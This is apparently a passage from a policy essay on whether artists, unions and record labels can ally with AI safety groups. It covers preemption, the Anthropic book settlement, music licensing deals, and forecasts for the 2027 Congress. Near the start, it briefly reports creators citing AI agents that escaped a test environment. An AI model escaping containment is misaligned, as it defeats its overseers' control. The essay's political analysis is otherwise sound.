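YouTube personalities also joined the AI safety movement in 2026. Their campaign, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for a global slowdown of AI development through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the campaign's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The best-known participants include Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer with 83 million subscribers, and the animation studio Kurzgesagt. The campaign advertises more than 300 million subscribers in total, but the real audience is smaller because many people subscribe to several of these channels.

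The campaign lists among its worries how many artists "have to compete with *copies of themselves*", along with deepfakes, AI-designed pandemics and human extinction. Its one demand is to slow AI down. The three creators whose reasons it quotes mention AI agents that escaped a test environment, damage to the environment and to creativity, and misinformation. None mentions consent or payment for AI training.

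Copying is a somewhat different concern for YouTubers than for illustrators. YouTubers' income depends largely on an audience that follows them personally, and an AI-made video can take viewers from them without copying anything. A slowdown in AI development might still protect their livelihoods, but so far the campaign is better evidence that safety groups can recruit people with large audiences than that the dispute over training data led creators to join the safety movement.

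### What federal preemption offered creators

Many AI companies would rather have one national law than different rules in every state. Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, could invalidate SB 53, the RAISE Act and bills like AB 412, so artists and safety campaigners had a common interest in stopping it.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a measure to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In the Open Markets Institute's *Center for Journalism and Liberty at Open Markets Applauds California Assembly's Passing*, the Center welcomed the Assembly's vote for AB 412 and denounced the House measure. Entertainers sought something narrower in Washington. In the letter covered by The A.V. Club's *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection*, they asked the government not to weaken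 copyright and to let AI companies negotiate licences as other industries do.

In July 2025 President Trump said that AI companies couldn't possibly pay for all the copyrighted material they train on, and in December he signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. But on March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for national legislation that offered creators two things they wanted. It would leave disputes over training to the courts instead of having Congress declare training legal, and it called for a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of people.

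SAG-AFTRA welcomed Trump's AI policy framework less than a month after signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The union's strong support was for the proposed law on replicas, though the headline of TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'* suggests it endorsed the whole framework. The union also agreed that courts should settle training disputes "without the need for new legislation". The passages TheWrap quotes from its statement don't mention preemption. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the studios, also welcomed the framework.

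The union's position is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with its campaign for AB 412. A company could disclose its training data under state law while a federal court decided whether the training was fair use. But Congress might well have overridden AB 412 along with the safety laws. The declaration that SAG-AFTRA had just signed says AI corporations should not be exempt from regulatory oversight. A national law could satisfy that principle only if it set strong rules of its own instead of merely cancelling the states' rules.

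Preemption would hurt actors less than it would hurt other artists. Actors' faces and voices would gain federal protection, and their union can negotiate with studios directly. Its executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). Freelance illustrators lack that option, and a law against replicas of people would not protect a painting style. If Congress overrode the states and left disputes over AI training to the courts, illustrators would have to wait for rulings in cases like the one against Stability AI.

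## What the shift predicts for future coalitions

Campaigners for artists' consent and campaigners against AI disasters want to restrain the same few companies, but they agree on only some laws. The table shows where six groups stand on seven policies. D (documented) means leading organisations in the group have taken the position publicly, or a survey or consultation found it among members. I (inferred) means the position is a guess based on the group's interests or its conduct on a related issue.

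| Policy | Creative unions and guilds | Independent artists | Free-software volunteers | Open-weight developers | Open-culture organisations | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data disclosure | For (D) | For (D) | For (I) | Against (I) | Mixed (D) | Mildly for (I) |
| Mandatory licensing | Mixed (D) | For (D) | Mixed (I) | Against (I) | Against (D) | No shared view (I) |
| Developer liability | For (D) | For (I) | Mixed (I) | Against (D) | Mixed (I) | For (D) |
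| Safety testing | For (D) | For (I) | Little interest (I) | Against strict rules (D) | Little interest (I) | For (D) |
| Limits on open weights | Mildly for (I) | For (I) | Against (I) | Against (D) | Against (I) | Mixed (I) |
| Pause in development | For a ban on superintelligence (D) | For (I) | Mixed (I) | Against (I) | No shared view (I) | For a ban on superintelligence (D) |
| Federal preemption | Mixed (D) | Against (I) | Little interest (I) | For (I) | Mixed (I) | Against (D) |

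Only 17 of the 42 positions are documented, and none of those belongs to free-software volunteers. The Free Software Foundation wants developers to release training data as a condition for calling a model free, not as a legal duty. Free licences also disclaim liability, so volunteers would probably resist a law that made authors liable for what users do.

The best evidence on disclosure comes from the TRAIN Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would let copyright holders check a developer's training records for their work. SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild endorse it, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). The position of open-culture organisations is less clear. They fought California's disclosure bill, AB 412, yet Creative Commons and Public Knowledge also criticise AI companies for lobbying against disclosure.

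Creative groups disagree about licensing. The Authors Guild's policy director told NPR that licences ensure "that training happens legally" (NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*), while SAG-AFTRA has said courts can settle the question without a new law. Safety groups' opposition to preemption is clearer, since Encode lists fighting it among its main policy work.

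Creative unions and safety groups have publicly taken the same side on liability, safety testing and a ban on superintelligence. Open-weight developers have publicly opposed them on liability and safety testing. Limits on open weights would probably divide creators from programmers more than any other policy, because an illustrator has little reason to defend downloadable models after someone has used one to copy their style.

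### What each motive implies for an alliance

If creators object mainly because AI threatens their income, AI companies can buy them off with licences. The price would have to cover the income they expect to lose, so an illustrator would need to be paid for years of lost commissions as well as for the use of old pictures. A licence can also change which side someone is on. A record company with a share of an AI service's revenue earns more as the service grows, so it has a reason to oppose a pause in AI development.

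People who object because training was unfair should be more reliable partners for safety groups on disclosure and accountability. Payment alone wouldn't satisfy those who wanted companies to ask first, and they agree with safety groups that companies should have to show what they did. But someone who cares only about consent would have no complaint about a dangerous model trained entirely on licensed books. Those who dislike private profit from shared work may prefer open weights, which some safety groups want to restrict.

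People who object to generative AI as a matter of identity will probably keep objecting after any licensing deal, and might readily support a pause. They might also reject testing and certification, since an official mark that a model is safe or ethically trained would help make AI respectable. An alliance could also lose their support through its own conduct, for example by illustrating a leaflet with an AI-generated picture.

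Complaints about practical burden give safety groups the weakest basis for a coalition. A maintainer whose server is overloaded wants crawlers to slow down, and has no particular reason to care about audits of frontier models.

### Whether creators leave once paid

Anthropic's settlement with authors is the largest test so far. On July 20, 2026, a federal judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement, which pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 pirated books. Rights holders claimed about 91 percent of the books (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). Only 350 valid opt-out requests came in, covering 1,802 works, or under 0.4 percent of the total (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026).

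The high take-up is weak evidence for the economic explanation, because even authors who oppose AI on principle had good reason to take the money. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), they gave up only claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of listed works, up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over later conduct or over what the models produce. An author who opted out on principle would have had to bring a separate lawsuit.

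Two lead plaintiffs' continued objections are more informative. Andrea Bartz, the novelist the case is named after, told NPR that authors must keep fighting and that companies were using AI "to essentially try to put us out of a job." Charles Graeber was due about $3,100 for each of two books and said that spending more than two years on the case had left him poorer. But lead plaintiffs are more committed than most of the 300,000 or so writers involved, and nobody appears to have surveyed the rest.

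The payments also gave authors a new complaint about fairness. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes authors who were angry that publishers would take half. One had lost an expected $4,500 because a publisher never registered three books, and that publisher would still collect half for two others.

But the settlement is a poor guide to what licences would do, because it compensated authors for piracy, not training, which Judge Alsup had ruled was fair use. Recent licensing deals in music are a closer comparison. Universal and Warner settled with the AI music company Udio in late 2025 and licensed recordings to it. Warner also settled with Udio's rival Suno, which agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on licensed material, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026).

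The record companies kept fighting after these deals. Warner and Sony sued Anthropic in August 2026, and Warner's chief executive called licensing the "most effective lever" while saying that lawsuits and legislation still mattered. Trade groups for record companies and music publishers also backed Thomson Reuters in the appeal case it won against ROSS (Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026)). News publishers also sign with some AI companies and sue others (Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026)). Companies evidently stay in the copyright fight after they are paid, and they have learned that suing one developer helps them sell licenses to the next.

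That makes it a doubtful partner for safety groups. The industry hopes to supply AI developers over the long term, so it wants them to keep buying as well as to pay. *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026), by the head of the Copyright Alliance, which represents such companies, presents licensing as something AI progress depends on.

Musicians may make steadier allies than their labels. In 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner for allegedly licensing its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the players. About two weeks later, 31 groups said in an open letter that AI companies should approach artists and songwriters first (Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse*). The Music Artists Coalition had broadly welcomed Universal's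 deal with Udio but feared that artists would end up "on the sidelines with scraps" (MusicRadar's *We've seen this before*).

Other artists' representatives objected to the licensed product itself. In their campaign, they complained that AI music dilutes the royalties of the musicians whose work it came from (Music Business Worldwide, *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*). A licence doesn't remove that threat, because the new songs still compete for listeners.

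So far these deals cover few individual creators. The Authors Guild's policy director told NPR that licences were "still rare" because the big AI companies were all in litigation over training. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright suits that month. Nobody yet knows whether freelance artists would stop campaigning after a fair offer, because hardly any have had one.

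### Barnett's case against an alliance

The AI safety movement began arguing about artists within days of the ArtStation protest in December 2022. Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, advised against adopting the policies of people who opposed AI art. His argument has four main premises:

1. AI development needs computing power, data and better algorithms, and a law that restricts one leaves progress in the others.
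2. Opponents of AI art don't share the fear of human extinction, so their preferred rules will reduce that risk only by coincidence.
3. A poor rule can be hard to replace once it is in force.
4. Limits on data could make AI harder to align (to give the goals its makers intend), because researchers might lose material they need.

Barnett concluded that safety advocates should not support a rule merely because it is better than nothing. He made an exception if very powerful AI were less than five years away, in which case he thought an alliance with "vaguely friendly groups" would be desperate but sensible. Anyone who now expects such AI within a few years can therefore accept all his premises and still favour an alliance.

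The first premise is sound. The second is true of most artists' campaigns, but it matters less than it seems, because people can support a useful law for unrelated reasons. SAG-AFTRA didn't need to believe that AI could cause human extinction to back safety plans for large models. Barnett also expected later chances to regulate AI explicitly for safety, and he was right, since California, New York and Illinois have now passed such laws. His third premise is untested at the federal level because Congress has not passed a law on training data.

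Commenters attacked the fourth premise hardest. One thought stricter copyright would hardly affect the data most useful for alignment, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, because most of it isn't public. Another pointed out that a rule that slows alignment research may still help if it slows dangerous research more. A commenter on the other side argued that today's models learn human values by imitating what people write, so shrinking the pool of writers would give fewer people any influence on those values. Neither Barnett nor his critics measured any of this. The premise is also too broad to use against artists' campaigns in general, because labels on AI pictures and disclosure would leave the data available.

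### Ellen's case for funding creators' lawsuits

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who wants to restrict AI development, took nearly the opposite view in 2023. Ellen argued that AI companies were already breaking copyright and privacy laws by scraping the web, so campaigners could enforce existing law without waiting for Congress. Creators were willing to sue but short of money, while AI safety had wealthy donors. Ellen also thought lawsuits were harder to weaken than legislation, because a company can lobby to dilute a safety bill but can only fight a lawsuit in court.

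Ellen hoped that lawsuits over data would become a template for lawsuits over working conditions, harmful uses and pollution. Funding without conditions might also reduce the hostility between people who study AI's present harms and people who fear extinction. A supporter compared such funding to a climate group helping villagers who oppose a coal plant because it would spoil their view. Together they may stop the plant, even though the villagers don't care about emissions.

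The analogy fails in an important way, because a win for the villagers gives the climate group what it wants, but a creator can win without stopping the model. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy its pirated files, but the company kept its models and may continue training. Critics had predicted that lawsuits would be a minor nuisance and alienate sympathetic people inside AI companies. One also warned that losing a case would set a precedent for the next, and Ellen conceded the point.

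US courts have partly confirmed that warning. AI companies can now cite the rulings they won in cases about books and Copilot, although ROSS lost its case. Ellen was right that creators could impose large costs without a new law, but there is little sign yet that those costs have slowed anyone's research.

### Leicht, McCoy and the risk of taking up every cause

By 2025 the argument had moved from artists to mass politics. That September, Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* warned that other causes would take over a popular campaign for AI safety. Leicht reasoned that technical arguments about losing control of AI don't bring people out to protest, so organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and technology companies. Useful safety policy also keeps changing as the technology does. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model,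 would by then have been calling for something unworkable.

Road-safety campaigners can point to falling deaths when they move from seatbelts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expected leaders to have trouble explaining changes of plan, and members to drift towards causes with clearer victories. He also feared that opponents would dismiss real public concern as the product of wealthy donors.

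Leicht objected to merging artists and other constituencies into one movement, but he did not reject artists as partners. He recommended narrow organisations that each speak for one constituency, and gave "artists and copyright" as a possible subject. In another essay, *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he explained that such groups unite easily against preemption because it threatens every group's favourite law, but split once somebody proposes a particular law. He doubted that the other groups would defend a safety clause if dropping it would save a bill on jobs or child safety.

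Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, argued in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, April 2026) that safety advocates need partners with members and votes, because persuasion alone can't match the AI industry's money. He expects Congress to pass something on AI, and thinks the organised groups that turn up will decide what it contains. He thinks lost jobs and surveillance both result from a few unaccountable executives and investors holding too much power.

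Some evidence supports his view that the movement is weak. A San Francisco march against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people that spring, and a 2025 poll cited by Transformer found that extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. In October 2026, progressive groups and the safety campaign Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

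McCoy explains why safety groups need allies, but not why those allies would protect a safety clause in the final negotiations. Leicht explains why they might not, but his own remedy, that safety advocates quietly trade some preemption of state laws for federal safety rules, is no less risky. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a similar trade in a bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of leading AI companies twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates, the allies safety groups need, objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). The bill was meant to win over safety advocates, but one safety group said it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes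 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Allies who share words but not aims

Some safety advocates worry about "conflationary alliances", in which people agree on a phrase because each gives it a different meaning. Bartz, for example, told NPR that the only thing that made sense to her was an international "non-proliferation agreement" for AI, the kind of treaty that safety campaigners want. But she was discussing how to protect authors from companies in countries that ignore US copyright law, so a copyright treaty could satisfy her without preventing anyone from building superintelligence.

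The groups also mean different things by "transparency." Illustrators want a list of the pictures in the training data, while safety groups want to know how a model behaved in tests and who can shut it down. The disclosures SB 53 requires don't include a list of training pictures, and a company could have answered every request under AB 412 without reporting any safety tests.

The advocates who worry most about this favour drastic policies, such as an international halt to frontier development. They think politicians will adopt such policies only if they understand why superintelligence is dangerous, and that talk of present harms distracts from that explanation. This is a good reason to keep the campaign for a halt separate, but a weaker reason to refuse help with disclosure or liability laws, because a legislator's vote counts whatever the motive. Groups can reduce the risk of misunderstanding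 by agreeing on a bill's text, including the clauses each would refuse to give up, before they announce an alliance.

Groups concerned about AI have mostly not yet formed coalitions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion between Hollywood writers, data centre protesters and researchers who study the most extreme risks.

### Whether data rules would slow the largest developers

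Safety advocates who support artists in order to slow AI need data rules that slow frontier companies. Licensing could easily help those companies instead, by burdening their smaller rivals more. If a law made every developer pay $3,000 for each of the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement, each would owe about $1.45 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay slightly more than that and stayed in business, but the same bill would take nearly three years' revenue from a company earning $500 million a year, SB 53's revenue threshold for a large developer.

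Ordinary licences would probably cost far less than $3,000 a book, because that amount was compensation for piracy and four times the statutory minimum. At $100 a book, licensing 480,000 books would cost $48 million. That is about a tenth of annual revenue for a company at the SB 53 threshold, which could afford it, but most university groups and volunteer projects could not. A fixed price per book also doesn't depend on how many customers a developer has, so the largest companies would pay the least per customer.

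Established developers have other advantages. They already have models trained before any new rule, and they can afford exclusive deals. They can also train models without novels or paintings, using mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Some Chinese companies train on the output of American models, a method called distillation. The copyright lawyer Dale Nelson told NPR that enforcement in China would be very difficult. A US licensing law might therefore cost American developers money while foreign competitors trained on their models' output.

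Penalties for past training would hurt the largest developers more. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work in the worst cases, or about $72 billion for 482,000 books. The judge who approved the settlement noted that courts have questioned such large totals, so an award of that size might not be upheld. A court could also order a company to delete a model and retrain it without the disputed works. Suno agreed to retire its model, so such a remedy is possible, at least for a small company that needs the record labels' goodwill.

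Mandatory licensing seems more likely to entrench the largest developers than to slow them, unless the fee rises with revenue or the law exempts small and non-commercial projects. Some safety advocates might accept that result, since regulators can monitor a few companies more easily than hundreds. Creative Commons and open-weight developers would consider it a disaster. Advocates who mainly want to slow frontier development would do better with limits on computing power, as Barnett's first premise implies, because a threshold can apply only to the largest models.

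### Predictions for the Congress that sits from January 2027

The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and sits for two years. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but President Trump can veto their bills. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expects Congress to have a short period in which it could pass an AI law, before presidential candidates start using the issue against one another in late 2027. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between Democrats who would compromise and those who want sweeping rules.

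**Disclosure legislation will return first.** Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the TRAIN Act. They will probably do so by June 30, 2027, with support from both parties and from SAG-AFTRA. The prediction fails if no such bill appears by then, or if only one party sponsors it.

**Congress will not pass a law by the end of 2028 that requires AI developers to obtain licences for training.** The White House believes that training on copyrighted work is legal and wants the courts to decide. In September 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI, as Giella reports. A voluntary licensing scheme is more likely, because the White House has suggested letting rights holders negotiate together without breaking antitrust law, which would help freelance illustrators.

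**Through 2027, Congress will not pass a law that overrides state AI rules without setting federal safety requirements.** Such a law would threaten artists, unions, child-safety campaigners and AI safety groups at once, so they would all oppose it despite their differences. This is the most likely of these predictions to hold.

**A combined bill would probably divide creators.** If a House or Senate committee approves a bill by the end of 2027 that combines preemption, audits of frontier models and federal protection against digital replicas, SAG-AFTRA will probably support it or stay neutral, since actors would gain protection. If the bill does nothing about training data, at least one of the Concept Art Association and the Graphic Artists Guild will probably oppose it. The prediction fails if, within 60 days of the committee's vote, SAG-AFTRA opposes the bill or neither artists' group does.

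**Record companies with AI licensing deals will not support a pause in AI development.** If the economic explanation is right, none of Universal, Warner and Sony will have endorsed a federal bill to halt frontier AI development by the end of 2027, even while they sue AI companies. An endorsement from any of them would refute the prediction and suggest that payment changes a company's interests less than the explanation implies.

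**Free-software organisations will stay out of any campaign to restrict open weights.** By the end of 2028, the Free Software Foundation, the Software Freedom Conservancy and the Open Source Initiative will not have endorsed a federal bill that limits who may publish or download a model's weights. An endorsement by any of them would refute this prediction and be much stronger evidence of a changed belief than a rule against AI-written code, because the organisation would be asking the state to stop people from sharing software.
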